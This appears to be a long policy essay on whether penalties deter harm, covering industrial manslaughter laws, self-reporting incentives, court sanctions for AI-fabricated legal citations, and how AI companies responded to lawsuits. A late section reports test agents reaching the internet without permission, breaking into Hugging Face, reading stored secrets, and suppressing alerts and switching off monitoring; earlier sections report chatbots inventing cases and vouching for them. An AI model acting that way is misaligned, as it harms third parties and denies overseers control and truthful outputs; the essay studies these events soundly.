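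Australian states have gone further by making individual officers liable too. HFW's *Industrial manslaughter offence in Australia* reports that by July 2024 every state and territory except New South Wales and Tasmania had an industrial manslaughter offence, and those two have since added one. Convictions have been rare there too. HR Legal (2024) lists two in Queensland, in 2020 and 2022, and one in Victoria. In the Victorian case, a court fined a stonemasonry company A$1.3 million in February 2024 over a worker crushed by a load that fell from a forklift. HFW reports that 175 workers were killed at work in Australia in 2023, though many of those deaths would not have involved a crime.

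Australian officials disagreed about whether an industrial manslaughter offence was needed. A Senate committee and a national review recommended it in 2018, but the national safety agency's 2019 advice to ministers did not, according to the NSW Parliament's *Industrial manslaughter laws*. Supporters thought existing offences were too weak to deter gross negligence, while critics thought they were sufficient and objected to making the crime depend on whether someone happened to die.

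There seems to be no causal study for Australia either. Researchers could compare states that adopted their laws early with those that adopted them late, because the states acted in different years. But in a state with 40 workplace deaths a year, the count typically varies by about six through chance, which would easily hide a 10 percent fall of four deaths. Researchers would do better to count serious injuries, which are more common, as the studies of workplace inspections did.

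### The Uber test car

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone.

Investigators also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Several months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It recorded its safety drivers on video, but managers rarely watched the recordings. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause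 and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case announced there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez, the safety driver, already had strong reasons to watch the road, and almost anyone's attention drifts during long hours of watching a machine that usually works. Uber's managers had decided in advance how many people to put in the car and how closely to supervise them, and fear of prosecution might have changed those decisions. Prosecuting Vasquez instead served as a warning to other safety drivers, who can't assign a second person to the car.

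Prosecutors may charge the person nearest the harm because that case is easiest to prove. Law professor John Coffee (2022) argues that the law can deter executives, but that senior executives are much harder to identify and prosecute. Responsibility for an AI system is often spread across several teams, and sometimes several companies, which could make this even harder. A law that threatens everyone involved may therefore punish mainly reviewers and operators.

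### Paying to stay quiet

So far, the chance of being penalised has stayed the same when the penalty rose. But a company can often influence that chance. Louis Kaplow and Shavell worked out in 1994 when an offender will report itself. If a company that stays silent has a probability q of paying F, it will report as long as the penalty for a reported harm is no more than

q × F

If a company that hides a harm has a 20% chance of being caught and fined €100 million, its expected fine is €20 million. A company that reports every harm and pays €20 million for each therefore has the same incentive to prevent harm as one that hides them all. Reporting also saves the regulator the cost of investigating and lets other companies learn from what went wrong.

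Now suppose the company can spend €15 million on measures such as lawyers and confidentiality agreements to cut its chance of having to pay from 20 to 10 percent. With F at €100 million, this would save an expected €10 million, less than it costs, so the company doesn't do it. If the legislature doubles F to €200 million, the same spending saves an expected €20 million, so the company does it. Its expected penalty is then 10 percent of €200 million, or €20 million, the same as before the increase.

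The company has more reason to prevent the harm than before, because each harm now costs it €35 million, including concealment. But without concealment, the cost would have risen to €40 million. The €15 million it spends on concealment makes nobody safer, and half as many harms come to light. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) replies to Becker's case for rare but enormous penalties. It concludes that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one, because offenders spend money on avoiding detection.

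A large penalty does more damage if it discourages a company from looking for problems. Jennifer Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that when a company is liable for whatever its employees do, monitoring them prevents some offences but also produces evidence of the rest.

Suppose a developer's agents cause ten harmful incidents a year, two of which lead to a penalty. If the developer monitored the agents closely, they would cause only six incidents, but its logs would help investigators trace half of those, so it would pay three penalties instead of two. If each penalty were €10 million, the developer would pay an extra €10 million a year, plus the cost of monitoring. If each were €100 million, it would pay an extra €100 million, so raising the penalty would make it even less willing to monitor.

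Whether a larger penalty encourages monitoring depends on how many incidents monitoring prevents. If monitoring reduced the ten incidents to two, the developer would pay one penalty instead of two, and a larger penalty would encourage it to monitor. This applies to a developer that can use its logs to stop an agent halfway through a break-in, but probably not to one that reads them months later.

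Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, recommend high penalties with large reductions for companies that monitor their employees and report what they find. In the example, if the standard penalty were €10 million per incident but €2 million for a reported one, the monitored developer would pay €12 million for its six incidents, compared with €20 million without monitoring. Their article is mainly about deliberate misconduct, but they say its basic conclusions also hold for unintentional wrongs where liability is strict.

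The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties severe enough to destroy a professional firm, as prosecution destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage its members from monitoring one another.

### When the penalty seems too harsh to impose

Jurors and regulators may also respond to the size of a penalty. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, they will convict less often as the penalty rises, because a wrongful conviction would do more harm. If this effect is strong enough, Andreoni adds, maximum penalties for every offence could encourage crime.

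Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, turned this into a simple rule. A judge weighs the chance that the defendant is innocent, multiplied by the fine, against the chance of guilt, multiplied by the seriousness of the offence. If the chance of innocence is 20 percent and the fine equals the harm, judges will punish unless they think wrongly fining someone is more than four times as bad as letting an equally large offence go unpunished. If the fine doubles, that threshold falls to twice as bad.

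To test the idea, Feess and colleagues paired up participants and set aside money for charity. One member of each pair could take the money, and in some versions it could also disappear by chance. The other saw only whether the money was gone, and could then impose a fine. A larger fine made people significantly less willing to punish, but only when the money might have disappeared by chance. As a result, the larger fine was less of a deterrent than it would have been if the punishers had ignored its size. In a similar experiment by Baumann and Friehe, the size of the sanction made no difference to how often people punished.

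Participants in the experiment had no lawyers and heard no evidence, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a real court. But AI cases will often involve the kind of doubt that mattered in the experiment. A jury may not know whether a developer's carelessness caused a harm or whether it would have happened even with proper care, and the jury could be more reluctant to convict if the penalty is several years in prison than if it is a fine.

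### Air traffic controllers and a nurse

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked prosecution, and journalists could obtain the reports. Denmark then passed a law that made reports confidential and protected people who filed them promptly from punishment. The protection did not cover sabotage or gross negligence. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 the year before.

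Danish controllers must have been keeping many incidents to themselves before the law changed, because they can't have become 65 times more careless in a year. The law changed confidentiality and punishment together, so it is impossible to tell how much each mattered. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer. And because the law removed the threat for most honest mistakes, we can learn little from it about what would happen if a legislature doubled an existing fine.

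Medicine borrowed this approach under the name "just culture". A hospital that follows it consoles a nurse who made an honest slip, coaches one who has drifted into a risky habit and punishes one who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units shows that error counts can mislead where people are afraid. Units with better, more approachable nurse managers had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to report errors, not that they made more.

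In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, meant to give Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, a sedative before a scan. She overrode a safeguard on the electronic medicine cabinet, took out a drug that paralyses the muscles, and missed several warnings. Murphey died. Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as colleagues noticed it. The hospital dismissed her and settled with the family, but it did not report the error to the state, although the law required it to. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip in 2018.

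A jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult in March 2022, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. As in the Uber case, prosecutors charged only the person who made the final mistake. She had admitted her error, while the hospital, which they did not charge, had kept quiet.

Nursing organisations warned that the verdict would discourage others from reporting errors. That seems likely, but there seems to be no good count of error reports before and after it. In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal prosecution for unintended errors, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Comparing error reports from Kentucky's hospitals with those from hospitals in neighbouring states might help show whether the threat of prosecution discourages reporting.

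### Leniency that isn't a free pass

Immunity can protect people who keep making the same mistake. A company that could report every skipped test and owe nothing would have no reason to run the tests. Kaplow and Shavell's rule avoids this by making the company pay for a harm it reports, but less than it would pay if someone else discovered the harm.

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived or reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and fix them. A company can't use the policy for a violation that caused serious harm, or for one it has repeated at the same site within three years. The agency can also take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Arlen and Kraakman reported that at least 18 states had their own protections for environmental audits by the end of 1996, but thought these protections failed to give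 companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the federal policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In a 2011 paper, Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations later complied better and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Disclosure may not have caused the improvement, since a company that volunteers its violations may already be trying harder. But the findings suggest that a company is most likely to disclose a violation if it thinks it may be caught anyway and expects better treatment for disclosing first.

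Coffee would grant leniency only for conduct that adds to deterrence, such as reporting violations and turning in those responsible. Arlen's view is similar. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* reports that she opposes letting companies escape liability merely because they have a compliance programme, but favours agreements to defer or drop a prosecution.

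Rewarding companies for turning in individuals makes sense for fraud, where the company can hand over whoever planned it. But after an unintentional lapse, a developer might earn leniency by naming the reviewer who missed an alert, even though its managers had given her too many alerts to read. Other reviewers would then learn not to report their mistakes.

### Reporting an AI incident

California and New York now require large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents, but neither state offers them a lower penalty for the harm they report. Suppose an incident causes $100 million of damage, and the victims have a 20 percent chance of tracing it to the developer if the developer says nothing and a 60 percent chance if it reports. Reporting would cost the developer an extra $40 million on average. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, so the fine alone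 would not persuade a developer that cared only about money to report, even if the state were certain to find out.

Developers have other reasons to report harms. An employee may expose a cover-up, and a jury that learns of one may award far more in damages. Concealment can also be a crime itself. For example, Cruise, a driverless-car company, admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report about a crash. But these reasons all depend on someone discovering the concealment, and the company may be the only one with the logs.

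The threat of prison could make employees more secretive inside the company. An American company has no right to withhold evidence on the ground that it would incriminate itself, but its employees can refuse to testify for that reason. After an incident, an engineer who fears prosecution may stop answering questions when the company most needs to know what the system did.

Near misses are easier to report because there is little or no damage to pay for. Weil's proposal to charge punitive damages for them would make developers more reluctant to report them. In the earlier example, a near miss that did $10 million of damage would cost the developer $1 billion in total. Halving the chance that anyone traced the near miss to the developer would save it up to $500 million, and regulators would lose an early warning of the disaster the damages were meant to prevent.

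## Have court sanctions reduced AI-fabricated citations?

The largest available record of penalties for careless use of AI comes from the courts. A lawyer asks a chatbot for past cases that support an argument, and the chatbot generates a fake one, called a hallucination, with a plausible name, court and date. The lawyer then cites it in a brief without looking it up. The lawyer is the deployer, and could have prevented the harm by searching a legal database.

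Opponents and judges waste hours looking for cases that don't exist, and sometimes the court rules before anyone notices. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a Georgia divorce in which the trial court issued an order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases.

Rule 11 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers fabricated citations. Whoever signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A judge who finds a breach can fine the lawyer, order the lawyer to pay the other side's legal fees, strike the brief or report the lawyer to the bar. The sanction must be limited to "what suffices to deter repetition" by that lawyer or others in the same position.

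In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim with a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for standing by the cases as well as for the original error. The programmer Simon Willison expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

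### From $5,000 to $110,000

The largest American penalty so far arose from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs in 2025 that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations. The judge called the case a "notorious outlier" and dismissed the plaintiffs' $12 million claim for good, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. According to *Oregon AI Sanction*, a guide from the legal data company Vaquill, the court made two lawyers pay $110,204.38 through orders in December 2025 and March 2026, with $15,500 of it as a fine and the rest for the other side's legal fees. The total was about 22 times the *Mata* fine.

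The fine followed the rates in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, where the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had fined a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation earlier that December. The *Couvrette* judge added the legal fees because "attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", and one who knew the size of the fine in advance might decide it was worth paying. Becker's reasoning is the same, and it applies to a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases and skips the check to save time, but not to one who believes the cases are real.

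Courts also punish what lawyers do after someone catches the error. In *Couvrette*, the judge found that the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, had tried to cover up the error by deleting the fake cases while leaving the legal claims they had supported. The Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) contrasts this with another Oregon case, in which a firm promptly admitted to two fake citations, put things right and avoided sanctions. Lawyers who read about both cases might learn to admit errors quickly rather than to check their citations.

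Courts can also struggle to collect penalties. By June 2026 Brigandi had not paid the $15,500, and the judge ordered him to show why he should not be held in contempt. He has since said he never used AI, and has asked the court to drop the sanctions.

The highest penalty has risen steeply, but most penalties are still closer to the one in *Mata* than to the one in *Couvrette*. Rodriguez found that fines on individual lawyers under Rule 11 ranged from $250 to $7,500, though one award of legal fees reached $85,567.75. Langham (2026) covers all American courts in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for Maryland's bar association. Four of the 97 monetary sanctions in 2025 were above $50,000, as were two of the 58 in 2026 by late July. The most common range in both years was $1,000 to $5,000.

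Even Oregon has not always followed its schedule of fines. In March 2026, a lawyer whose brief cited 15 hallucinated cases faced a fine of at least $16,500 under the schedule, but the court reduced it to $10,000. The presiding judge noted the lawyer's serious health problems, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors occurred*.

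### More cases, and fines in a smaller share of them

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 2,203 matters on October 19, 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*. Langham used the same database to count American cases. There were 11 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, followed by a much steeper rise:

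| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| Lawyers responsible | 208 | 256 |
| Unrepresented people responsible | 308 | 405 |
| Monetary sanctions | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Referrals to disciplinary bodies | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The database gained about 1.4 American cases a day in 2025 and 3.2 a day in the first seven months of 2026. In both years, courts imposed a monetary sanction about once every four days. If these figures are right, the daily number of cases more than doubled, while the chance of a monetary sanction after a court noticed a fabrication fell by half.

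Much of that fall may not be real, because courts often impose sanctions months after the fabrications are found. In *Couvrette*, the defendants pointed out the first fake cases in April 2025, but the fine came in December and the fee award came the following March. Many 2026 cases may still end in a fine.

The figures for a given year also change as Charlotin adds cases and details. Jukka Ruohonen's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) found 51 American fines among the 719 incidents in the database by mid-December 2025. Seven months later, Langham counted 97 American monetary sanctions for 2025 alone. The difference could come from late additions or from coding, for example if only one of the two counts included awards of legal fees.

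Lawyers' share of the cases barely moved, from 40 to 38 percent, so the drop in the rate of monetary sanctions probably doesn't come from courts going easier on a growing share of people without lawyers. Even if courts had imposed every monetary sanction on lawyers, the share of lawyers' cases that led to one would have dropped from 47 to 23 percent. The mix of cases could still matter in other ways, for instance if more of the lawyers in 2026 had made a single mistake and admitted it.

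In Ruohonen's tally, the usual outcome is mild. About 28 percent of the incidents worldwide led to a warning and 19 percent to a fine. In 2 percent the court imposed no sanction, and in another 2 percent it dismissed the case. These figures are only approximate, because he got them by searching the database's text for certain patterns, which left about half of the incidents unclassified. Most of the American fines were below $5,000.

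### Have the sanctions failed?

Rodriguez argues that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and quotes a federal judge who wrote in 2025 that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". He proposes four changes to Rule 11 or the official guidance on it:

- The guidance would spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves, including checking that each case exists and supports the point. According to Demir, the State Bar of California and the Texas Supreme Court have proposed similar rules of their own.
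- Judges would always ask whether a lawyer had acted reasonably. In New York's federal courts, a judge who raises the matter himself must currently find bad faith. One such judge imposed no sanction on a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, over three fake cases, because the evidence showed at most "extreme carelessness".
- Lawyers would lose the 21 days they now have to withdraw a faulty filing before an opponent can ask for sanctions.
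- Judges could make lawyers pay the other side's legal fees more easily.

Paying legal fees would make the penalty more severe, while the other changes would mainly clarify the duty or make a penalty more certain. Dropping the 21-day period would let opponents alert the court sooner, but it would also remove a reason to correct a mistake quickly. It might not affect many cases, because Rodriguez notes that federal judges usually raise fake citations themselves, and the period doesn't apply when they do.

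His argument that sanctions have failed relies largely on the growing number of cases. That number could grow even if sanctions worked. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1 percent contain a fabricated case. The next year they file 100,000, but fear of sanctions has cut the share to 0.5 percent. The number of briefs with fabricated cases would rise from 100 to 500, even though each brief was half as likely to contain one.

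Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contain fabricated citations, because nobody counts AI-assisted filings. Lawyers' use of AI has grown since *Mata*. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54 percent of lawyers at American private firms said they used generative AI at work. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases, and Charlotin invites readers to send him any he has missed.

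The chatbots have changed too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users, on the same 92 requests for legal documents. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name and reference didn't match. The earliest versions hallucinated around 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to a low of 1.23 percent for a version from mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. A lawyer who never checked citations would therefore have filed about five times as many false ones with GPT-5.1 as with the mid-2024 version, for the same number of citations. Newer versions also tended to cite more cases per document.

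Many of those responsible seem not to have known about the danger, which is a better reason than the rising count to doubt that fines have done much. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. In many of them, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 40 percent had 25 lawyers or fewer. Most American law firms are small, so this doesn't show that small firms are more careless, but their lawyers have fewer colleagues to warn them. Another 160 cases involved people without a lawyer, who are even less likely to have read about *Mata*.

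Some people repeat the mistake even after a direct warning. In *Witkins v McGreevy*, the Oregon Supreme Court ordered people who had cited fake cases to explain themselves. Less than 12 hours later, they filed a declaration that cited at least four more fake cases. They blamed a service called "LegalAI" for the earlier errors. One case can't show how most people respond, but these filers didn't check their citations even when they knew the court was watching.

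### A study that could settle it

The lawyer Oliver Roberts points out in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) that no federal office keeps a central record of AI sanctions, so nobody can say whether larger ones deter. He wants Congress to require such a record, as it already does for some sanctions in bankruptcy cases. The record would help track penalties, but it would omit every fabrication that a court missed.

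Researchers could instead compare Oregon, which published its list of fines on December 3, 2025, with similar states that have no such list. They could randomly sample appeal briefs filed in each state before and after that date and check every citation themselves, so the results wouldn't depend on how many fabrications each court noticed. An anonymous survey of the lawyers who signed the briefs could estimate how many had used AI. If the share of AI-assisted briefs with a fabricated case fell further in Oregon than in the other states, the list would be a likely cause.

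Researchers would need about 2,300 briefs from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the share from 2 percent to 1 percent in Oregon alone. They would need more to compare that drop with the change in another state. The comparison could also understate the effect, because lawyers elsewhere may have read about the Oregon cases and become more careful.

A fall in fabricated citations in Oregon could also be due to better information. In a notice, the Oregon courts tell anyone who uses AI to verify that each case exists, that each quotation appears in it and that each summary is reasonable, and also warn of sanctions. To separate the effect of the reminder from that of the threat, researchers could add courts that have told lawyers to verify AI output without setting fixed fines. They could find candidates in *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of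 AI*, a searchable list of court rules from the law firm Ropes & Gray.

Federal courts disagree about whether a sanction requires a finding of bad faith, and a careless lawyer is less likely to be sanctioned in courts that require it. If fabrications were equally common in both groups of courts, after allowing for differences in AI use and types of case, this would suggest that the chance of a sanction has little influence on how carefully lawyers check their citations.

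### Making the check cheaper

Suppose checking a brief's citations takes $500 worth of a lawyer's time, and an unchecked brief has a 20 percent chance of containing a fabricated case. The court notices half of the briefs with fabricated cases and imposes a $5,000 fine for 19 percent of those it notices. Skipping the check then costs the lawyer an average of $95 in fines, so a lawyer who cared only about fines would skip it unless the fine exceeded $26,000. But if software could find 80 percent of fabricated cases for $10, it would save him an average of $76 in fines, and he would use it even if the fine stayed at $5,000. Embarrassment and lost clients probably worry real lawyers more than the fine does, but cheaper checking would still make them more likely to check.

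Software also helps with lapses, because a firm can set it to run on every brief without anyone having to remember. But it has to check citations against an independent source. One of the *Mata* lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case it had fabricated was real, and it answered yes.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 short legal texts, most of them excerpts from real briefs, and planted errors in half of those excerpts. They then tested how well AI systems found the bad citations in 390 of the texts. The systems could search the web and a free database of court opinions. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of its warnings were correct. That is about 120 false alarms for every 100 errors in the texts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, found about 63 percent of the errors and raised about 20 false alarms for every 100 errors. Real briefs contain fewer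 errors than these texts, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

The systems were best at detecting nonexistent cases, the error at issue in *Mata*. All but the weakest model found more than 80 percent of them. GPT-5 found only 53 percent of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

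Real cases that don't support the argument are harder to catch than fabricated ones, because a search for the case's name won't reveal the problem. They appear in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, or 42 percent. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations a passage of legal text together with the source it cited. The models detected 93 to 100 percent of the errors when Verma had swapped in an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they detected only 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Models that caught more errors often flagged more correct citations too. On court opinions, GPT-4o had the highest detection rate for wrong pages but also flagged 35 percent of the correct citations.

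Checking one model's answers against another's can reduce errors. Demir asked models to choose which legal ruling a case had been cited for, and sometimes left the right answer off the list. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong ruling in 18.4 percent of questions. Accepting its answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed lowered this to 9.4 percent and raised the cost by about 1 percent. However, people would have had to review 12.7 percent of the questions unnecessarily, up from 3 percent. This was a multiple-choice test, so the benefit for real briefs could be larger or smaller.

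For people without a lawyer, access to case law may matter more than the size of the fine. Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search, while Canada has a free one that covers all its courts. They worry that heavier sanctions would stop people who can't afford to check their citations from using AI, while professionals continued to benefit from it.

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, suggests that courts screen documents at or before filing. A screening system could immediately tell a filer that it can't find a case and ask for a copy or a correction. Current tools are good enough at spotting nonexistent cases to make this useful, though a person would have to deal with the false alarms. Anyone who ignored the warning and cited a fake case would be taking a known risk, and a fine would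 be more likely to deter that than to prevent a mistake nobody had pointed out.

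## Have lawsuits and fines changed how AI companies behave?

Lawsuits against AI companies can last for years, whereas a lawyer who cites a fake case usually learns the penalty within months. AI companies often change their products long before anyone pays, so the order of events helps show which threat, if any, a company was responding to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had warnings before its test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

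OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on July 21. By July 29 it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to find out what the agents had done. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to the company that it had traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face detected it and told the FBI. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop all tests of this kind until it could show it could run them safely.

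OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) described the company's new safeguards. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had started to isolate risky work more strictly from the internet and now required automated monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated its most capable models with tools. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

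OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. In June, the staff on call let the test continue. The new rule should make this kind of misjudgement rarer, because an engineer who isn't sure what an alert means no longer needs a reason to stop.

Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). On September 16, after the Alabama subpoena, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of worrying behaviour by its models. California issued another subpoena on September 30.

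California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, saying it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed.

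OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two would owe a total of $400,000, far less than the $4 million to $15 million that experts told Fortune (2026) OpenAI had probably spent on computing power just to investigate the hack. But the court might instead count each person OpenAI misled as a violation, and a million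 people would bring the total to $5 billion. The range is so wide that OpenAI could hardly have worked out its expected penalty in advance.

### Why OpenAI might have changed anyway

The August announcement came 90 days before California sued. Deterrence could still have played a part, since it is supposed to work before anyone sues, and 15 states had sent OpenAI a threatening letter two weeks before the announcement. However, OpenAI had paused some of its riskiest work immediately after the break-in and brought in outside investigators before the letter arrived.

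OpenAI also had reasons to act even if nobody could sue it. Axios reports that the agents had broken into OpenAI's systems as well and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for its security tools. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Chief executive Sam Altman gave another reason to a journalist, whom the blog thezvi quotes, saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

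Investors and customers were also watching OpenAI. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while several states investigated the safety of its chatbot's users. A company in that position has a lot to lose from another break-in, whatever the legal penalty.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. They may have feared lawsuits like the ones OpenAI was facing, or the news may have prompted them to check their logs. Environmental managers surveyed by Thornton and colleagues similarly reported reviewing their own programmes after hearing about other companies' fines.

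An announcement is also weak evidence that a company has become safer. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta's suit could still make a difference, because OpenAI can drop a voluntary safeguard when it gets too expensive but would need a judge's permission to drop one that a court had ordered.

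### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on October 22, 2024. That day, Character.AI announced new protections for minors and a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline. The company had probably started work on these before the suit, because they would have taken more than a few hours to build, but it may have known that a suit was coming.

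In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers. In March 2025 it began sending parents reports on how much time their children spent on the site. In May a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case, which made it more likely that the company would have to pay. The biggest change came on October 29, 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, when the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

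Lawsuits were only one of the pressures on Character.AI by then. In September, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and children. In mid-October, Governor Newsom had signed SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. The company also had fairly little to lose from the change, since it said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

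In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. By then, Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended conversations.

OpenAI made changes sooner after being sued. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued on August 26. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls 34 days later, on September 29. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours and switch off some features, and OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026, it began estimating users' ages to restrict what minors see.

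A few weeks after the suit, Bonta was pleased with OpenAI's response. He said in Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) that the company had sent some of its top people to meet with his office and was working urgently on changes.

OpenAI had a particular reason to keep Bonta happy. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, were reviewing its plan to restructure so that it could raise more money from investors. During the review, they met OpenAI's lawyers and wrote to the company about harm to children, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. In October they let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions that included safety commitments. An objection from either state could have cost the company far more than the Raine family could hope to win in court.

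California was also considering new legislation. In September 2025, the law firm Kelley Drye (2025) told clients about a state bill that described companion chatbots without adequate safety protections as a "reckless social experiment" on children. Governor Newsom later vetoed the strictest bill and signed the milder SB 243, but OpenAI could not have known he would do so when it designed its parental controls.

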